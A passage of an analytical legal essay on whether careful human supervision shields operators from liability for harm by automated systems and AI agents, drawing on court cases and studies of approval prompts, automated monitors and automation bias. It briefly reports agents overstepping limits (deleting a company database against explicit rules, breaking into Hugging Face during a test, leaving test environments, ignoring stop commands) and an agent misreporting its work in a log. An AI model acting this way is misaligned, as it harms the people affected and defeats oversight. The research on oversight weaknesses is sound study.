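Most of these standards emerge only after an accident. American securities law has tried to state one in advance. Under section 15(b)(4)(E) of the Securities Exchange Act, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can penalise a brokerage firm for failing to supervise someone who breaks the securities laws. The same provision contains a *safe harbour*, a set of conditions that guarantee protection from the charge. The supervisor must meet two of them:

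- Procedures existed, along with a system for applying them, that one could reasonably expect to prevent and detect such a violation as far as practicable.
- The supervisor reasonably carried out his own duties under those procedures, and had no reasonable cause to believe that people were not complying with them.

The first condition covers the design of the system and the second its use. Neither requires the system to have caught the wrongdoer. The rule concerns penalties and does not settle whether a cheated investor can recover his money.

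The SEC charged Theodore Urban, general counsel of the brokerage firm Ferris, Baker Watts, with failing to supervise a broker who had manipulated the market in a stock. Urban had looked into warning signs and recommended dismissing the broker, but executives in charge of sales kept him on. In 2010 an SEC administrative judge found that Urban counted as the broker's supervisor and had supervised him reasonably. The Commission dismissed the case in 2012 because its members were evenly divided, so the case gives other supervisors little certainty.

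The leaders of the investment bank Salomon Brothers did worse. In April 1991 they learned that Paul Mozer, who ran its trading in government bonds, had submitted a false bid at a Treasury auction. They agreed that the bank should report it, but for months nobody did, and nobody investigated Mozer or restricted his work. He submitted more false bids. In 1992 the SEC penalised three of the executives for failure to supervise. They settled, so no judge tested their defence, but it is difficult to see how the safe harbour could have covered the executives after April, however good the bank's procedures were, because they knew that Mozer had ignored those procedures.

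### The factors that recur

Six considerations turn up again and again, whether the case is about a cow, a child or a bond trader.

- *Past record.* A clean record lowers the standard of care and often decides the case for the defendant. It does so only if he would have noticed trouble, which is why the diary in Aue was more persuasive than a keeper's memory would have been.
- *Place and people exposed.* The same animal needs closer supervision beside an inn or a motorway than on a remote track. The equivalent for employees is the access they have, such as a pass key.
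- *Cost of a physical barrier.* Once the danger is known and confined to one spot, a cheap barrier makes it very hard to rely on warnings. Over a whole mountain pasture, the cost usually excuses the farmer from fencing.
- *Interval between checks.* Courts have accepted half an hour for a five-year-old and a night for an electric fence. The interval depends on how quickly the situation can change and whether something else, such as the current, provides protection in the meantime.
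- *Competence of the supervisor.* There must be enough people, they must be able to do the job, and their equipment and instructions must allow them to do it.
- *Response to warning signs.* Trust is reasonable until there is a specific reason to withdraw it. After that, the defendant has to act, and the duty continues even after he has lost control.

No court has turned these factors into a formula, and they can conflict, as when a gentle dog runs loose in a crowded park. The response to warnings is probably the most important, because a poor response can outweigh all the others. The farmer in Tyrol, the Salomon executives and the keeper of the Aubrac cows had arrangements that might have been adequate if they had not been warned.

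Diligent supervisors discover more warnings, which can make them more exposed to liability when courts ask what a keeper knew. Courts partly correct for this by also asking what the keeper could have recognised. The keeper without a voltmeter was liable even though she did not know her electric fence was dead.

### How often the defence succeeds

Nobody appears to have counted how often this defence succeeds. A Zurich lawyer who represented Matter told Beobachter that his client's defeat was "not an isolated case", and the magazine adds that claims against Swiss keepers repeatedly fail because of this defence. German judges stress that the requirements are strict. According to the BLE guide, German keepers generally find it easier to prove that they took care than to prove that care would have made no difference.

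The farmers won three of the six Austrian supreme court cases about suckler cows, but these cases are a poor sample. Farmers' liability insurers can settle the clear cases, and a victim with weak evidence may never sue. A proper estimate would need the insurers' files, including the claims they paid without dispute.

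## What courts and regulators have said about supervising automated systems

Very few courts have had to judge how well somebody supervised a machine. No reported judgment appears to have decided whether the operator of a modern AI agent supervised it closely enough to avoid liability to a stranger. The closest decisions concern a share-trading program, two cars, a chatbot, a search engine and some lawyers who relied on ChatGPT. Several of these decisions rested on grounds other than supervision.

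| Case | What went wrong | Basis of the decision | Did the quality of supervision decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital (2013) | A trading program sent millions of unwanted orders | Breach of a rule on brokers' controls | Yes |
| Uber test car (2018, plea in 2023) | A self-driving car killed a pedestrian | The safety driver's guilty plea | For the driver, but no court ruled on the company |
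| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | ChatGPT invented court decisions | Lawyers' duties to the court | Partly |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | A chatbot misstated the airline's refund rules | Negligent misrepresentation | Partly |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) | A car on Autopilot hit two people | Product liability | Only for the driver's share of the fault |
| Google's AI summaries (Munich, 2026) | A summary accused a publisher of running scams | Google's authorship of the summary | No |

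### Knight Capital's order router

Knight Capital was a brokerage firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the router sent out millions of orders in response to 212 small ones. In about 45 minutes it traded more than 397 million shares, and Knight lost over $460 million.

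The fullest official account of inadequate supervision of a machine is the SEC's order penalising Knight Capital, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). A technician installing new code missed one of eight servers, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that signalled when an order was complete, and it never retested the old function. The new code reused the switch that had once turned that function on. When orders reached the eighth server, the old function ran and kept sending more orders without the signal to stop.

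Nobody had checked the technician's work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to do so. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that named the router and an error in the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, senior staff did see a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, so someone had to watch it, and it did not display the limits, so that person had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong that morning.

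Knight had no instructions telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

The SEC also criticised the firm's earlier reviews. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, but did not cover what would happen if the router failed. In October 2011, another part of the firm had mistakenly used test data for live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could send bad orders.

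The SEC announced that Knight had to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no judge tested them. Its trades had moved prices, which left some other traders worse off and some better off, but the penalty did not compensate anyone and the order did not address the traders' losses.

The rule that Knight broke required brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of their market access, including controls that block certain orders before they go out. A court hearing an ordinary negligence case might not require as much. The SEC also wrote knowing what had gone wrong, which made it easy to say that a simple double-check could have averted the episode. But Knight would have struggled to defend itself even before a judge who allowed for hindsight, because it lacked so many inexpensive precautions.

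### The safety driver in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Vasquez was looking down for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the impact.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber. The car's sensors had picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software kept reclassifying her and did not predict her path. Uber had switched off the car maker's emergency braking while its system was driving, and relied on the safety driver to deal with emergencies. A few months earlier, it had reduced the crew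 of each test car from two people to one. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

Prosecutors found in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide and pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within weeks of the death, for an undisclosed sum.

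The driver's plea determined only her criminal responsibility, though it is sometimes treated as proof that the human supervisor carries the blame for an autonomous car. Because of the settlement, no civil court decided whether Uber had supervised its drivers adequately, and the investigator's findings suggest that the company would have had trouble proving that it had. Selecting a driver and telling her to pay attention is not adequate supervision if the employer has footage of her and rarely watches it.

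Even if Uber had supervised Vasquez well, it might still have been liable, because employers can be vicariously liable for their employees' negligence. A human supervisor can therefore make the victim's case easier to prove. The family did not need to show what was wrong with the software if they could show that an Uber employee was looking down when she should have been watching the road.

### Lawyers who did not check what ChatGPT wrote

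In *Mata v. Avianca*, a claim against an airline, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting brief cited invented court decisions. A colleague signed the brief without reading any of the decisions. When doubts arose, Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. He later told the judge that he had taken ChatGPT for a search engine and "just never could imagine that ChatGPT would fabricate cases", according to Pearson's *Whodunit?*, a law review article on who should be liable for AI.

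In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but held that lawyers must make sure their filings are accurate. The fine rested on bad faith as well as carelessness, because the judge found that the lawyers had kept defending the decisions after the other side and the court had said they could not find them.

Pearson uses the story to introduce his argument that ordinary users should not be liable for merely careless use of AI. The lawyer is an awkward example of an ordinary user because he had a professional duty to read the cases he cited and could have discovered the problem in a few minutes with a standard legal database.

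An Alabama case from July 2025, *Johnson v. Dunn*, comes closer to a supervision defence. A partner at a large law firm, Butler Snow, had added invented citations from ChatGPT to motions in a prisoner's lawsuit. The judge removed three of the firm's lawyers from the case and publicly reprimanded them. She did not sanction the firm, because she found that it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct and had responded properly when it was discovered. The firm had warned its lawyers about the risk beforehand, and afterwards it paid outsiders to check other filings.

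The decision shows that a court may decline to sanction an organisation that took precautions, even though they failed. The same reasoning would not easily apply to a claim for damages. A sanction punishes misconduct, so it makes sense to spare those who did nothing wrong. But if the invented citations had lost a client his case, the firm would normally have had to pay for its partner's carelessness, despite its precautions.

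### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. Air Canada's website chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused him a refund.

In February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay a customer its chatbot had misled about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

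Moffatt's claim against Air Canada was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a false statement made without reasonable care. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate, but it did not explain what care would have been enough. Air Canada had given it no information about how the chatbot worked or how anyone had tested or monitored it, so the tribunal had no evidence of oversight to assess.

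Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer included a link to the correct rules. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

Schneier sees the case as a possible precedent for a general duty of care over chatbots, but the decision gives limited support for that. The tribunal's rulings do not bind other courts, and the airline's duty arose from its dealings with a customer. The engineers who lost their drawings to the architects' agent had no such dealings with the architects.

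### Google's AI summaries in Munich

Google displays an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. In January 2026 someone searched for a Munich publisher's name together with the German word for "scam", a word that Google's search bar had suggested. The summary began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher to companies it had no connection to. None of the web pages the summary relied on made that link, and the first one did not mention the publisher.

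The publisher and its subsidiary complained through their lawyer on 2 February. Google answered that it could not process a complaint sent to the address they had used and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

In LG München I (2026), a regional court ordered Google on 28 May not to repeat most of the accusations. Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000, and it had to pay 80 per cent of the court costs. The publishers had not asked for damages.

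Google's main defence in Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026, English translation) was that it merely displayed other people's information. A search engine that does no more than this is liable only if it fails to act after learning of an obvious violation. The court instead treated the summary of search results as Google's own statement, because the summary contained newly worded evaluations of the results and claims that appeared in none of them. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) describes the case as an ordinary falsehood judged under an unusual legal theory.

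The provision the court relied on requires anyone who causes an interference with another person's rights to stop it, whether or not they were at fault, so proof of careful supervision would not have helped Google. Google claimed it had met its duty of care because a revision by machine learning had removed the text. The court still saw a risk that the accusations would return, because Google had not given a binding promise to stop and, as PPC Land reports in *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, its algorithms could not reliably rule out a repetition.

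The judges nevertheless thought that Google could check a summary against the pages it was based on, automatically if necessary. They did not decide whether Google had to do so only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not made the comparison.

At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the linked sources. LG München I rejected this argument because readers' ability to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse the person who made it, and because this summary gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if everyone had to read all the sources anyway. An operator who sells an agent's output as a way to save time would face the same difficulty if he argued that others should have checked it.

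Schneier estimates that Google produces about 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on an error rate of 10 per cent and five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the true number is lower. But any realistic figure would still be too high for people to read the summaries before publication, so the only practical supervision is automatic checking and a quick response to complaints.

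The ruling is preliminary, and Google planned to appeal (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026). German courts do not treat every summary as Google's own statement. Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court considered summaries that recommended cheap imitations of a company's perfumes. It held that Google was not itself using the company's trademarks, partly because the summaries stayed close to the search results (SKW Schwarz, *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged*, 2026).

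A claim for damages would raise the question of care more directly. In Germany the publishers would normally have to prove fault to recover their losses. In Canada the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the distracted driver

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, on Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly injured.

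McGee, who was meant to supervise the car, settled with the victims separately. The victims also sued Tesla for selling a defective product and giving inadequate warnings. They argued in part that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for, and did too little to keep drivers' attention on the road.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. In Florida each party normally pays only its own share, so Tesla owed $42.6 million in compensation. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 and found that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

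Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in July 2026, when several outsiders filed briefs supporting the company. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) opposes any duty for car makers to install features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury put most of the responsibility on the driver. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

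The case was about what Tesla built and sold. It does not establish how an operator should supervise a machine, except that the operator should not be looking for a phone while doing so. It does show that a developer may be held liable even when a human was supposed to be watching. If the verdict stands, other developers may have to plan for supervisors whose attention wanders.

The verdict came more than six years after the crash. At that pace, a court might not decide a contested claim over the 2026 agent incidents until the 2030s.

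### The FTC chairman on agents as tools

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at an event in Austin on 25 September 2026 that he would resist "anthropomorphizing" AI agents for as long as he held the post. He considers them tools and thinks "the man who wielded the hammer" should bear the consequences (WCBM, *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI*, 2026). He also claimed that when companies had said an agent broke loose, the records later showed that people had told it to do what it did.

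The claim is too simple for the known incidents. OpenAI had set its models a hacking test, but it had not told them to break into Hugging Face. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke its operator's explicit safety rules, as Brinsa points out. It was able to delete the data because the operator had left a password-like token where the agent could find it, in an unrelated file.

Calling the agent a tool rebuts Air Canada's argument that the software is responsible for itself. But careful supervision might still excuse the operator, because a person who uses an ordinary tool carefully is usually not liable for an accident.

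According to Brinsa, no statute, rule or court decision supports Ferguson's remarks. His earlier record also suggests he would not hold companies liable for everything their AI does. In 2024 he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a company is liable for a customer's misuse only if it knows or has reason to know that the customer will break the law. American law applies a similar test to people who keep animals with a dangerous tendency.

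In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan treats Ferguson's interest in audit trails as a federal standard in practice, under which companies will need tamper-proof records of who authorised each task and what permissions and limits applied. That reads too much into a conference comment, but a company that cannot produce such records will struggle to show what it told its agent to do.

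Five days after the event, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). The investigation reportedly covers the companies' safety controls for agents and the cases where agents left their test environments. If it ends in a detailed order like the one against Knight, that order could be the first official account of what was wrong with the supervision of an AI agent.

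### How these demands compare with those for animals and people

Most of the factors that courts consider for animals, children and employees reappear in the Knight order. The unread e-mails resemble the dead electric fence in Dresden, because in both cases nobody had arranged to look at the available information. Knight's technicians had no instructions for an emergency, which put them in a similar position to the employee whose employer told him to move young cattle alone. Knight should also have told its staff when to disconnect the router, just as the German farmer had a duty to call the police when his heifer escaped.

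An automated system can leave its supervisor much less time to step in than a child does. A court accepted checking on a five-year-old every 15 to 30 minutes, but Knight's losses built up within 45 minutes, and the agent at PocketOS did its damage in about nine seconds. People cannot watch closely enough to prevent such harm, which explains why the SEC attached so much importance to limits that block orders automatically, even when nobody is watching.

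The SEC also expected Knight to learn more from its past mistakes than the rule on known propensities would require. The October 2011 mistake involved a different system and a different cause, yet the SEC thought it should have led Knight to review all its controls. That expectation is reasonable for a firm whose systems share staff and procedures, but it would be harsh for a small business that runs one agent and reads about an unrelated failure elsewhere.

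The architects' approval prompt would look weak under the Knight findings. A list of two hundred folders without owners' names has the same defect as a monitoring screen that doesn't show limits, because the person watching cannot see what matters. The architects could instead have capped the number of folders the agent could delete at once, or blocked it from other firms' folders. They could also have written down who should cut off its access and when.

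These precautions cost little, and a court might well expect them. But the Knight order may be less helpful on testing. Knight's router followed fixed instructions, so a proper test of the old function in 2005 could have revealed the fault. An AI agent can act differently on the same input, so a court would need to ask more than whether the architects had tested theirs. Limits on what the agent can access are likely to count for more than testing.

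## How far human oversight prevents harm by AI systems

A supervision defence makes sense only if supervision prevents at least some harm. A sound fence holds most cattle, and a watchful parent can take matches away from a child. Researchers have started to measure how many of an AI agent's mistakes human supervisors catch, and most results are discouraging.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents. The developers set controls in advance, planned the work together with the agent, watched it and reviewed the result. They aimed for efficient oversight, not perfect oversight. Many agents also ask for permission before individual acts. For liability, it helps to distinguish four forms of oversight:

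| Form | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each act | A harmful act that the prompt describes clearly | Danger that the prompt does not show, and acts late in a long series of prompts |
| Watching and interrupting | Slow or repeated errors | Acts that finish within seconds |
| Setting limits in advance | Any act the limit covers, at any speed | Harm that the agent can do within its limits |
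| Reviewing afterwards | Errors that somebody can still correct | Irreversible acts, and mistakes that look plausible |

### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. An operator can therefore reduce automation bias by hiring experts, but cannot eliminate it.

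Training people to use AI does not fully prevent them from following its bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, doctors could consult a chatbot's advice on six cases and were free to reject it. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases averaged 73.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.9 per cent for those given error-free advice. Both groups had the AI, so the trial measured the harm from bad advice but did not test whether doctors do better without any.

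Other experiments are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point in 3.9 per cent. Both groups more often rejected correct advice. But the experiment did not test whether people notice a problem that the machine fails to mention, as somebody supervising an agent often must. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign in doctors' notes that the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments.

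Human oversight sometimes fails because it takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. Approving an agent's request usually takes one click, while checking it may take several minutes.

Passing only the doubtful cases to a person could reduce the effort of oversight, but the person may still accept the AI's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this approach on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the AI was right, but made no significant difference where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, 61 per cent of people adopted its suggestion.

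An often-cited meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites it less precisely, as evidence that the combination does worse on average than either alone. The experiments predate today's agents, and a court would need a different comparison, between the AI with a supervisor and the same AI without one. A supervisor who catches a few errors is better than no supervisor, unless he also overrules a lot of correct work.

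### Approving each act

The largest body of data on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Users approve 97 per cent of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article put the figure at 93 per cent. High approval rates alone are weak evidence of how well users review requests, because most requests are harmless.

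The company therefore had an outside firm hire 1,053 testers for a coding study, without telling them what the study was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when they appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check, in which a separate AI model reviews each action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

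Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake would have had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own files. The company found a smaller gap in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. But users had chosen their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

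People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 acts. Seven of the acts, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every act blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven. It probably helped that the prompts were in plain language and that there were only 18. Some of the unrequested acts were fairly harmless, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people allowed.

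Professionals admit that their attention varies. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully and 20.6 per cent said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said approving requests defeats the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

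People seem to review a plan more carefully than a single action. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. Some of them surely just prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how much harm they prevented, but it suggests that they read the plans. The architects whose agent deleted the engineers' drawings might have done better with one plan that listed the deletions by folder owner than with a prompt for every deletion.

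### Watching and interrupting

As users gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). The company sees this as a change of strategy, from checking everything to stepping in when necessary.

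That may be right, but the figures do not show how much harm the interruptions prevented. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32 per cent of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Oversight also decreases as the work gets harder. On the company's service for software developers, a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex.

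People are bad at monitoring a machine that nearly always works, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises her as arguing that automation leaves people with the monitoring role they are worst at. Uber's safety driver in Arizona and the Tesla driver in Florida both had that role.

Even an alert supervisor needs enough time to intervene and a reliable way to stop the system. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database acted too quickly for anyone to react. Yan mentions a safety researcher who had told her agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Typed instructions are not a reliable way to stop an agent, because they work only if the agent follows them. An operator who wants credit for being able to intervene should have a way to cut off the agent's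 access without going through the agent.

### Setting limits in advance

Software can enforce a limit at the agent's own speed and without fatigue, but only if somebody sets the limit. In Yan's experiment, some participants could set rules in advance that allowed the assistant to spend money, send information, delete things or read private data, forbade it to do so, or made it ask first. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the acts that went beyond the task. As a result, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the people who were asked to approve every act.

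The few "never" rules blocked all 31 of the acts they covered. People in all three groups of the experiment felt equally in control, so an operator's sincere belief that he was in control is weak evidence that he actually was.

Professionals are also less cautious in practice than they say they are. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56 per cent said they would never give an agent full administrator rights, yet a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off.

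Errors can also arise when a rule is turned into a working limit. Yan used an AI model to sort an agent's tools into categories such as deleting or spending, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The rules failed to block 14 per cent of the tools they should have blocked. A plain restriction, such as giving the architects' agent no access to other firms' folders, avoids this problem because it needs no interpretation. But it does not protect the folders the agent needs for its work.

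The automatic check in Claude Code is a more flexible limit because it evaluates each action in context. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, an early version wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user had authorised, often because it treated a vague request such as "clean up the PR" as permission for drastic action. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

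### Reviewing afterwards

Review after the event can do a lot of good where mistakes are reversible, and most are. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions taken by its customers' agents cannot be undone. However, an AI model classified the actions for this estimate, and agents take so many actions that even 0.8 per cent is a large number.

The bigger problem is that reviewers miss the mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic tests but had a hidden fault. Although the instructions warned that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code, the programmers fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults with usable results. When they missed a fault, they still rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of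 5 in 79 per cent of cases.

In this experiment, beginners caught 17 per cent of the hidden faults and advanced programmers caught 57 per cent, although the groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no difference. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The time a reviewer spent is therefore better evidence of care in court than the reviewer's confidence.

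Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found similar lapses when people supervised an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another, the agent recorded in its log that three items were in a shopping cart, and the participant believed it although the browser showed two. An agent's account of its own work can contain the error the reviewer is looking for.

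AI systems also produce too much for people to review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) quotes a developer who used to produce a few hundred lines of code a week and now, with agents, produces 10,000 to 20,000. Nobody reads that much code closely every week, so firms review samples, rely on automatic tests or let the work pile up.

### Attempts to make supervisors better

The best-studied remedy is to make people decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. According to *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, this reduces overreliance, but people prefer and trust designs that do not require it. It is also awkward for agents, because the architects would save little time with an agent if an employee had to list the unused folders before seeing the agent's list.

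Better explanations have had mixed results. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarizing earlier research, notes that they can make people rely on an AI too much, and that they help mainly when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. The format of an explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes a study in which step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists use the AI's advice well, whereas a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but were not meaningfully more accurate, and were more confident when they missed an error.

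Warnings may work best when they are brief and well timed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested several ways to alert people to manipulative replies from a chatbot. The only warning that made a significant difference compared with no warning appeared at the moment of the manipulation and did not require a written reflection.

Seeing the agent fail also makes people more attentive, though perhaps not for long. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks that came right after a visible failure by the agent, and 1 of 11 when a single faultless task came in between. The numbers are small, but they fit the decline that Anthropic's testers showed over a long session.

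An operator could plant harmless fake errors among the real prompts. That would keep reviewers alert and let the firm measure how many errors they catch. German courts have expected employers of professional drivers to make similar unannounced checks. Few firms will be able to prove that an employee's approval was a real safeguard until they test their reviewers in this way.

### When a reviewer would have missed the mistake anyway

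These findings create a problem for the causation limb of the supervision defence, the plea that proper care would have changed nothing. Suppose the architects had switched off the approval prompt and let the agent delete anything. If the engineers sued, the architects could admit that nobody was supervising, but cite the study with 1,053 testers to argue that an employee would have approved the deletion anyway.

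An English court that accepted the comparison would have to agree, because a likelihood of 86 per cent is more than enough proof, though a German judge might still have doubts. Under ordinary fault liability, the engineers would be worse off because they would have to prove the opposite. The less effective human supervision is in general, the less legal risk an operator takes by providing none.

The result looks even worse across many cases. The same study suggests that if a hundred firms left their agents unsupervised and each had one such accident, reviewers would have prevented about 14 of the accidents. But each firm can show that its accident was probably not one of those 14, so none of the firms pays.

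A court could answer that the legal test is proper supervision, and that a proper reviewer reads every prompt. A firm without a reviewer could then no longer argue that supervision would have made no difference. But if the standard is a reviewer who never tires, a firm that employed a normal, conscientious person will often fail the care limb too. If the standard is a normal person, the firm with a reviewer avoids liability because it took care, and the firm without one avoids it because care would have made no difference. Under either standard, employing a reviewer gives the firm little legal advantage.

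General statistics are also a poor guide to a particular accident. The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues caught the hidden fault 8 per cent of the time in one task and 75 per cent in another. Yan's participants blocked most of the unrequested acts, while Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous ones, so an expert witness could choose a study to suit either side. It would be better for the architects to test the actual prompt. They could show a hundred office workers the list of folders as their own employee would have seen it, after a realistic number of earlier prompts, and count how many object. Without such evidence, the architects might well fail this part of the test.

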